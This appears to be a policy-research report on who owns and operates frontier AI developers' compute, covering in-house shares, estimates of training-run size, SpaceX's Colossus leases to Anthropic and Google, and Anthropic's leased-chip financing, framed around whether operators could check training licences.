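The rented share of frontier developers' compute seems to be growing. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 are 420,000 H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta's laboratory, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI. Counting OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute as rented and the rest as in-house gives an in-house share of about 59%. Over the following year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew almost fivefold, while that of the other three grew less than fourfold.

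The 2024 figures are less certain, however. The interval for DeepMind runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100 equivalents, and it depends on an assumed share of Google's fleet that Epoch AI calls a "fairly unprincipled guess". Errors in the 2024 figures could account for some of the apparent fall from 59% to 52%.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony, about three times the 2025 total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic would by itself have reduced the in-house share of compute in December from 52% to 48%.

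Epoch AI expected in its newsletter that OpenAI and Anthropic would roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world total tripled. If the three in-house developers only kept pace with the world, their share would fall to about 45% by the end of that year. No comparable forecast exists for DeepMind or Meta's laboratory, and the trend could reverse if either parent company decided to favour its own models.

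## What share of frontier training runs used in-house compute

About half of the leading developers' compute was in-house at the end of 2025, but a licence would apply to individual training runs, where the in-house share is different. Epoch AI has published size estimates for 16 large models that the five developers have announced since 2023. The kind of company that controlled the machines is reasonably clear for 15 of them. Six of those 15 (40%) were trained on in-house compute. Weighted by FLOP, the in-house share is 72%, mostly because of two xAI models, Grok 3 and Grok 4.

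### Why a fleet is a poor guide to its training runs

Most of a fleet's work would never need a training licence. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors.

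Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates, also from press reports, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude took at most another 7%. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That internal use is also inference, but the prospectus does not report it separately. Anthropic says its customers wanted more compute than it had, so the 27% partly reflects a shortage of chips.

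Most of a developer's research compute budget goes to work other than the final training runs that produce its models. Before a final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of OpenAI's released models at 9.6% of its research and training compute spending in 2024, or about 7% of its total compute spending. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public.

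The 9.6% figure depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread some of its research compute costs over two years, when the stated period was "multiple years". A longer period would raise the research total for 2024 and lower the final runs' share. The percentages are also shares of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, for example between runs or after a failure. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other research, they would account for about 18% of the FLOP at 9.6% of the cost.

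Experiments take so much compute because a mistake in a final run is expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who says developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run.

A lab can increase its research budget without making its final training runs larger. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its research compute spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI had found better methods of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training on text and other data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could achieve the same performance as before with a tenth of the main training.

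A final training run takes up a large block of chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those chips made up between a tenth and a quarter of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024. The middle of those ranges, about 63,000 chips for 122 days, comes to 185 million chip-hours. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply the same amount in under five days if every chip could work on one run.

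Counting only the final runs of released models also misses some runs that would need a licence. Most experiments would fall below a high threshold, but a full-scale training run for a model the developer later abandons would not. Denain and Wu's method includes the cost of such runs in the other 90% of OpenAI's research spending, and developers don't publish lists of them.

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever worked. Generating those attempts is inference, which Denain and Wu assume uses chips less efficiently than the main training does. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning therefore occupies more chips for each FLOP that counts towards a threshold. A cloud company may also find such a run harder to distinguish from ordinary inference.

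### The largest runs with published estimates

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The five developers made 23 of them, and the list gives a compute figure for 15 of those. The table adds Grok 4, whose compute Epoch AI estimated later, and Grok 5, which has a publicly known training site but no published size. Epoch AI assigned the reliability ratings. Blank cells mean that evidence is missing.

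| Model | FLOP, in units of 10²⁵ | Reliability | Site | Who controlled the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 | | | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI |
| Grok 4 | 50 | | Colossus 1 | xAI |
| Grok 3 | 46 | High | Colossus 1 | xAI |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | Speculative | | Amazon or Google |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | Low | Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 | High, but preliminary | | Meta |
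| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | Low | | Google |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | Speculative | | Amazon or Google |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 | High | | Meta |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | Low | | Microsoft |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | Low | | Amazon or Google |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | Low | | Amazon or Google |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | High | | xAI or Oracle |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | Low | | Microsoft |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Low | | Microsoft |
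| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | Low | | Amazon or Google |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | Low | | Google |

Only four rows list a site. Epoch AI places Grok 4's training at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" in May 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). The evidence for GPT-4.5 is less direct, because Epoch AI worked out the Goodyear cluster's size from satellite images and an outside estimate.

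In the other rows, the last column is an inference from where each developer got its compute at the time. OpenAI used Microsoft's data centers. Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main suppliers. Meta signed its large cloud contracts only in late 2025, after it had announced both Llama models, so those runs were almost certainly in-house. The same inference would not work for a Meta model trained in 2026. It also can't establish whether Grok 2 was trained in-house, because xAI, according to Epoch AI, rented from Oracle at least through 2024.

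The FLOP estimates vary widely in quality. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 and of its training data, and the FLOP follows from those two numbers. For many closed models, Epoch AI instead estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose training compute is known. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude Opus 4's figure is even less reliable, because Epoch AI inferred it from the likely size of an earlier, smaller Claude model. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

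GPT-4.5 shows how much the method matters. The figure in the table comes from test scores, but the cluster's size and the length of the run give a second estimate. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, the low ends of Epoch AI's two ranges give

$$40{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.34 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

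The high ends give 4.8 × 10²⁶, and the middle gives about 2.2 × 10²⁶, more than three times the figure in the table. The second estimate is probably better. Epoch AI preferred the cluster evidence when it estimated the run's cost, because it knew more about the chips and dates than about the FLOP.

The gap in training compute between GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 is much smaller than it appears in the table. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, a third more than the 185 million for GPT-4.5. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to sustain 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, or 29% of their peak 8-bit speed. At 34% of the 16-bit peak, the same number of hours would yield 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 estimates rest largely on vague statements from xAI.

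### The in-house share by number and by FLOP

Leaving out Grok 2, whose operator is unclear, and Grok 5, which has no FLOP estimate, 15 runs remain. The six in-house runs are Grok 3, Grok 4, the two Llamas and the two Geminis. Their share of the total FLOP is

$$\frac{50 + 46 + 5.2 + 5.0 + 3.8 + 1.6}{154.7} = \frac{111.6}{154.7} \approx 72\%$$

Counting Grok 2 as either in-house or rented would change the in-house share of runs by at most four percentage points and of FLOP by about one, which is less than the effect of other choices.

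| Runs counted | In-house, by number | In-house, by FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-4.5 at 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40% | 66% |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 as one run of 5 × 10²⁶ | 36% | 60% |
| Without Grok 4 | 36% | 59% |
| Without Grok 3 or Grok 4 | 31% | 27% |
| With one more rented run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 38% | 28% |
| With one more in-house run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 44% | 89% |

The third row allows for possible double counting. Epoch AI scaled up its Grok 4 estimate from what it knew about Grok 3. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's main training, adding the two figures counts that training twice.

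The last two rows show how much a single missing run could change the shares. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be roughly on trend a year after Grok 4. It would also be larger than all the other runs in the calculation combined. Adding it would bring the in-house share by FLOP to 89% if the run was in-house and 28% if it was not, but would hardly change the share by number of runs.

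Licensing rules would require a check of each run, so the share by number is the better guide to how often a cloud company could do it. The share by FLOP is useful only to the extent that larger runs are more dangerous. They may not always be, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute.

The share by number is also imperfect because it depends on the threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly qualify, while Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 could each fall on either side, depending on which estimates are right. The in-house share is 100% if neither qualifies and 50% if both do. There are too few runs of this size for any percentage to mean very much.

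### Runs without published estimates

The published evidence over-represents developers that publicise their clusters. Only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 have both a named site and a FLOP figure in the table. For those three runs alone, the in-house share is 67% by number and 94% by FLOP. xAI publicised Colossus heavily, so its models make up most of the well-documented runs.

Epoch AI's list gives no FLOP figure for another eight models from the five developers, four from OpenAI and four from Google. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI does not estimate their training compute from test scores because the extra inference also raises the scores. The operators for all eight can still be inferred in the same way as for the older models. Including them gives 10 in-house runs out of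 23, or 43%, which is close to the original 40%. This larger count may include some training twice, since OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on models it already had.

The gap is wider for 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep their training compute secret. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, which is weak evidence that nobody had done a larger one. Epoch AI projected from earlier trends that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but the table has at most four.

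The missing models' effect on the in-house share depends more on who trained them than on how many there are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the least about their training compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 35% of the three developers' combined compute. If their unpublished runs divided in the same proportion, adding those runs would pull the in-house share by FLOP well below 72% but leave the share by number of runs near 40%. This is only a rough indication, because a developer's total compute is a poor guide to its training runs. It also assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to do their largest runs in the cloud.

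## Clusters run by SpaceX, Meta and Google

xAI, Meta and Google did the six in-house training runs counted above on machines they controlled, but they acquired those machines in different ways. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had rented from a cloud company before it built its own data centers in a hurry. Meta could draw on the data centers behind Facebook and Instagram. Google designs its own chips as well as running its own sites.

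By late 2026 all three were also in the rental market. SpaceX was renting machines to Anthropic and Google, Meta was renting from several cloud companies, and Google was renting capacity both to and from other companies. The table gives planned capacity for Prometheus, Hyperion and Crux AI.

| Cluster or fleet | Capacity | Owner | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | over 300 MW | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic |
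| Colossus 2, Memphis area | about 946 MW in September 2026 | SpaceX and outside investors | SpaceX | SpaceXAI and its tenants |
| Prometheus, Ohio | about 1 GW | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | up to 5 GW | Meta and outside investors | Meta | Meta |
| Google's fleet, many sites | about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Google | Google | Google and its cloud customers |
| Crux AI | 500 MW in 2027 | Crux AI, backed by Blackstone and Google | Crux AI | possibly Meta |

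### SpaceX's two Colossus sites

xAI was still renting from Oracle in 2024, the year in which OpenAI took capacity originally intended for Elon Musk, who founded xAI and runs SpaceX, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. xAI meanwhile converted a factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, reports. Some of the haste was at the neighbours' expense. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that the site's gas turbines at first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls, because xAI classed them as temporary.

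Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities puts the mix at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so this mix comes to about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is 300,000 H100e, so the site may have more of the newer chips than the bank estimates.

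Mirae Asset blames the mix of chips for poor training performance. Chips in a large run must synchronise, so a GB200 that finishes early sits idle until the H100s finish. xAI's utilisation was reportedly 11%, against 40% or more at Meta and Google. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus 1, so the stronger claim in a Tom's Hardware headline, that the cluster couldn't be used to train Grok, can't be right.

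The 11% is also hard to reconcile with those runs. At 11% of peak 16-bit speed, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would have yielded about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of its estimate of the model's training compute. The 11% is more likely an average that includes idle chips. Axios says it is unclear how much of the figure reflects a lack of demand. xAI could also have avoided the waiting by running a job on the 150,000 H100s alone. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that Colossus 1 is fit only for inference.

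Colossus 2 uses only Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked it the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The financial newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, put it at about 550,000 chips after Google signed its lease in June. If all of these chips are as fast as GB200s, they equal about 1.4 million H100e, which matches the expansion target Epoch AI reports.

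The outside investors who own part of Colossus 2, perhaps through an SPV, don't normally have a say in which programs run. Lenders don't either when a company borrows against a site it wholly owns, another arrangement that Epoch AI mentions. Lenders might take the chips after a default, but until then SpaceX decides how the machines are used.

### How SpaceX became a landlord

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would lease all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. SpaceX had more chips than Grok's users needed. Its prospectus describes the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk said he was comfortable leasing the site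 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

Anthropic soon rented part of Colossus 2 as well. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). For that Anthropic was to get about 325,000 chips across the two sites. In June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, as Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) reports from SpaceX's filing. With about 730 hours in a month, the prices per chip-hour are

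$$\frac{\$1{,}250 \text{ million}}{325{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$5.30 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$920 \text{ million}}{110{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$11.50$$

Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, but most of Anthropic's chips are older. If Colossus 1 has 300,000 H100e and each rented chip in Colossus 2 counts as 2.53 H100e, Anthropic pays about $3.00 per H100e-hour and Google about $4.50. On the same assumptions, the contracts Anthropic signed in May cover about 570,000 H100e, equal to nearly half of its total supply at the end of 2025.

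Anthropic then rented more capacity from SpaceX under agreements and amendments signed through October. Its payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

Renting out computing capacity is now SpaceX's main AI business. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's $7.56 billion. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX also rents to Google and the AI developer Reflection AI. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes the business as closer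 to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's.

SpaceXAI can still train in-house on a large scale. Robonomics estimates that Google and Anthropic had about 205,000 of the 550,000 chips in Colossus 2 after the June deal. The other 345,000 would be about 870,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's later expansion either reduced that remainder or required new chips. At Google's price, the additional $1.85 billion a month would buy about 220,000 chips. Without new construction, that would leave SpaceXAI about 125,000 chips in Colossus 2, or 315,000 H100e. At 34% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, those could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The true remainder is probably larger, since SpaceX's capital spending across all its businesses was $19.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating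 profit as public company*).

### Musk's right to take the compute back

When the Anthropic deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". This resembles the power of refusal that an operator-based regime relies on, but it would come from a contract rather than a law. The contract may not include this right, since Fortune (2026) notes that the formal press release did not. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

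The right to cancel is better documented. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, either party could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice. According to Gizmodo, Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Anthropic's filing lists two non-cancellable periods, which end in January and March 2027. After those dates, SpaceX can give notice without showing any harm. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* gives a more ordinary reason SpaceX might cancel, which is to get the chips back if it needs them to train Grok.

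SpaceX's power to cancel is a poor substitute for a licence check, because the contract doesn't oblige SpaceX to find out what Anthropic is training. SpaceX also has strong commercial motives to cancel, because Anthropic competes with Grok, and to keep the contract, because Anthropic pays about a third of SpaceX's bills.

The 90-day notice period is another weakness. Epoch AI's low estimate for the length of GPT-4.5's training run is also 90 days, so a developer that received notice on the first day of such a run could finish it before losing the machines. SpaceX controls the site and could disconnect Anthropic much sooner, but it might have to pay damages unless the contract contains the harm clause. A licensing law could remove that risk by requiring the disconnection.

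### Meta as builder and tenant

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the company's two largest AI clusters in July 2025. Meta planned to open Prometheus, in Ohio, in 2026 with about 1 gigawatt, and to expand Hyperion, in Louisiana, to as much as 5 gigawatts over several years. According to Epoch AI, Meta will own Hyperion jointly with others. If Meta alone runs the machines, however, its financial partners won't be able to check a training run there.

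Meta is also renting more capacity. Its cloud contracts, which began in 2025 with suppliers such as Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, include one with Nebius worth up to $27 billion, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026). A further multi-year deal to use TPUs through Google Cloud was reported in April 2026. By early December Meta was close to two more TPU deals, each reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. One was with Google Cloud, and the other, for about 375 megawatts, was with Crux AI, a new company backed by Google and the investment firm Blackstone.

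Neither deal had been signed at that point, and both reports came from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. But the amounts are large enough to change Meta's position. If the 375 megawatts covers only computing equipment, it would be about 366,000 H100e at the 977 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI used for Anthropic's TPUs and Nvidia chips. That is four times Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute Meta rented at the end of 2025.

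Meta had not announced any sale of its own spare capacity by early December 2026. In July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell that capacity, though the strategy could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell by more than 10%, partly because investors feared that Meta would rent less from them. Later that month, Reuters reported that Meta was in talks to lease compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

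Meta started an enterprise business in September that sells models, agents and coding tools. Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending* found no specific plan to lease out data centers. In December Meta was still exploring the idea, which Zuckerberg had said "makes sense".

The dates may explain why Meta is renting chips while it looks for tenants. Crux AI plans to open its first capacity in 2027, whereas chips that are idle now earn nothing until someone uses them. If Meta leases machines to Anthropic, it will become the outside operator for a rival's workloads, as SpaceX did, while remaining the only operator of its own workloads.

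### Google as landlord, tenant and chip supplier

Google said on its February earnings call, quoted by Epoch AI, that it expected its cloud business to take just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026, about the same share as in 2025. Some of that compute runs Gemini for business customers, so less than half of Google's compute goes to outsiders running their own models.

Google also rents chips from SpaceX. It described them as bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses, according to The Next Web. On the assumptions above, they come to about 280,000 H100e, or 6% of what Google owned at the end of 2025. SpaceX controls these chips and could in principle check a licence, but it isn't fully separate from Google, which reportedly owns around 6% of it, according to robonomics.

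Google has also begun to place its chips in data centers that other companies run. In May 2026, Blackstone announced the venture now called Crux AI, with an initial $5 billion of equity and a plan to open 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Meta's proposed lease would take three-quarters of that capacity. Google supplies the chips, software and services, and Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a Google executive for more than two decades, leads Crux AI. Demand was higher than expected, and Crux AI asked banks to increase its loan from $22 billion to $29 billion.

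Trading Center's *Meta tratta 375 megawatt con Crux AI* describes Crux AI's product as a service that combines data-center capacity, operations, networking and access to TPUs. Crux AI would therefore be the natural party to check a licence if Meta used the machines for training. If Google DeepMind used them, Crux AI would do the same check, but it depends on Google for its chips and software and is run by a Google executive. A rule that only required the developer and operator to be different companies would accept both cases. To distinguish them, the rule would also have to cover ownership and dependence.

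### Why developers build their own compute

Owning compute makes the most financial sense when chips are scarce. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in October 2026 that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. If so, a customer who rents at those prices for three years pays for the installation about three times over. Johnsen was speaking to investors as a seller of compute, and the calculation depends on the shortage lasting. But his claim is consistent with the wider market. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026.

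Google also saves money by designing its own chips, which lets it avoid Nvidia's prices and fit the design to the work. In April 2026 it announced one TPU for training, the 8t, and another for inference, the 8i. Two further versions followed, including one that protects confidential information during processing. Few other developers could do the same, because a custom chip recovers its design cost only if it has a very large number of users or one very large user.

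Owning the machines also gives a developer more control over how it uses them than renting does. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that SpaceX can rent its chips to customers, train Grok on them or use them for its satellite internet service, Starlink. As a tenant, Anthropic has to plan for the possibility that a competitor will take back a large part of its compute with three months' warning. Musk's experience in 2024 shows that capacity can also go to a rival before a customer gets it.

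Speed is a weaker reason to own a data center than Colossus suggests, because ownership saves time only for a company that can build faster than the cloud companies can find it space. Building a large data center usually takes years, and shortages of transformers, grid power and advanced chips can delay it further. xAI built Colossus much faster because it reused a factory and ran its own turbines. For Anthropic in May 2026, renting was quicker than building because Colossus 1 was already running.

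### Where the move to ownership has reversed

Owning chips costs a company most when it has overestimated demand, because idle chips still need maintenance and lose value as newer ones appear. SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. According to Axios, leasing out Colossus 1 let SpaceX avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down on unused chips just before it sold shares to the public.

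Building at this scale also requires heavy borrowing. Analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in its 2028 fiscal year, and its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut's report. Renting can also involve long commitments. Meta's regulatory filings show about $825 billion in future commitments, mostly for AI infrastructure.

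The clearest reversal involves Colossus 1. Within about two years, xAI went from renting Oracle's machines to training on its own, and SpaceX then leased those machines to a competitor. Meta has partly reversed course by renting compute in addition to running its own sites, and Google has done the same on a much smaller scale through its lease from SpaceX. SpaceX, Meta and Google are all still building.

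Compute can also return to in-house use. The coding company Cursor first shared Colossus with xAI under a partnership to develop models, which Epoch AI placed somewhere between a cloud deal and an acquisition. SpaceX then bought Cursor, which made Cursor's use of Colossus internal without any chips having to move. If SpaceX gives notice as soon as the non-cancellable periods of Anthropic's leases expire, it can also have all of that compute back for Grok by the end of June 2027.

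## How OpenAI and Anthropic are moving from cloud contracts to direct control

OpenAI and Anthropic rented about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly half of the five leading developers' compute. Both are now arranging capacity that no cloud company would control. Anthropic has agreed to lease about 4.5 gigawatts of chips, more than three times its total capacity in 2025, and OpenAI says it will own and operate data centers. Most of this capacity does not exist yet, and public evidence suggests that both companies still got most of their compute from cloud companies in late 2026.

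### Anthropic Direct

The best evidence on Anthropic's plans is its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 26 October. Amendments on 2 and 10 November filled in totals left blank in the first version. The prospectus calls the new approach Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips directly and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The first such facility opened in 2026.

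Cost is one reason for moving to direct control. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, and says this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic also wants to depend less on its competitors. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and compute requirements (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An operator-based regime relies on the same insight, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to leave the cloud contracts that would make a licence easy to check.

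Anthropic is leasing far more than it is buying, at least for now. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Other companies are constructing the buildings and buying the chips, and they can borrow the money because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

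About a dozen data centers for Anthropic are under construction in North America, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek news site ot.gr. Several of the builders are former cryptocurrency miners, which already had large power connections. One of them, TeraWulf, has reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

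Anthropic is also adding data-centre landlords. In August it announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that GIC and Macquarie's funds will own Theseus, which will develop and operate sites for Anthropic alone. The partners did not disclose capacity, budget or locations. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks about a further gigawatt, which Anthropic would lease directly from a developer controlled by the investment firm Apollo.

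Under the new approach, Anthropic takes on some risks that a cloud company usually bears. It has to coordinate separate contracts for chips, buildings and electricity, and some payments are due before the machines work. Its chip leases last five years, but some of its power and data-center contracts last 20, so it will have to fill the same buildings with several generations of chips.

### How the first TPU lease works

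The first large lease is Anthropic's five-year commitment to roughly 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which the Financial Times calls Big Sky, borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic. It repays the lenders out of the rent. Funds managed by Apollo lead the lenders, which also include Blackstone and several banks. The lenders have committed $34.5 billion and release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

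Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what these lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment.

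The buildings have separate owners and debt. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the finished buildings and supplies them to Anthropic. At the Lake Mariner site in New York State, TeraWulf subsidiaries own the buildings and Fluidstack has a ten-year lease. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for "deployment and operating services". Google has promised to cover part of the landlords' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

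Anthropic pays about $7.2 billion a year for the first batch of chips and can buy them after five years for $95, according to documents the Financial Times saw. Five years' rent comes to $36 billion, slightly more than the vehicle borrowed. The lease is therefore economically close to a purchase on credit, although the vehicle holds legal title to the chips.

The table follows the chips and the building through the arrangement.

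| Step | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer puts up the building | Project company | None yet | None yet |
| Fluidstack rents the building | Project company | Fluidstack | None yet |
| AI XPV Platform buys the racks | AI XPV Platform (chips), project company (building) | Fluidstack | None yet |
| Anthropic leases the racks | AI XPV Platform (chips), project company (building) | Fluidstack (building), probably Anthropic (machines) | Anthropic |
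| Anthropic stops paying | AI XPV Platform or a buyer (chips), project company (building) | Fluidstack (building), new leaseholder or buyer (machines) | New leaseholder or buyer |
| Anthropic buys the racks after five years | Anthropic (chips), project company (building) | Fluidstack (building), probably Anthropic (machines) | Anthropic |

The contract between Anthropic and Fluidstack is not public, so the extent of Anthropic's control is unclear. The Financial Times describes the chips in Anthropic Direct as ones that Anthropic itself controls. But "operating services" could mean just replacing failed parts, or it could also include running the network and deciding who may log in.

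Although the arrangement involves many companies, it provides little outside oversight of training. Under the published terms, the lenders, Broadcom, and Google gain rights only if someone stops paying, so Fluidstack is the only outside party that might see a training run during its normal work.

A second deal, announced on 26 October, has the same structure, with $63 billion from Blackstone and three banks. A new company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom's promise could cost it up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News. If a gigawatt costs about as much as in the first deal, $63 billion would pay for a little under 2 gigawatts.

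### Anthropic's contracts by type

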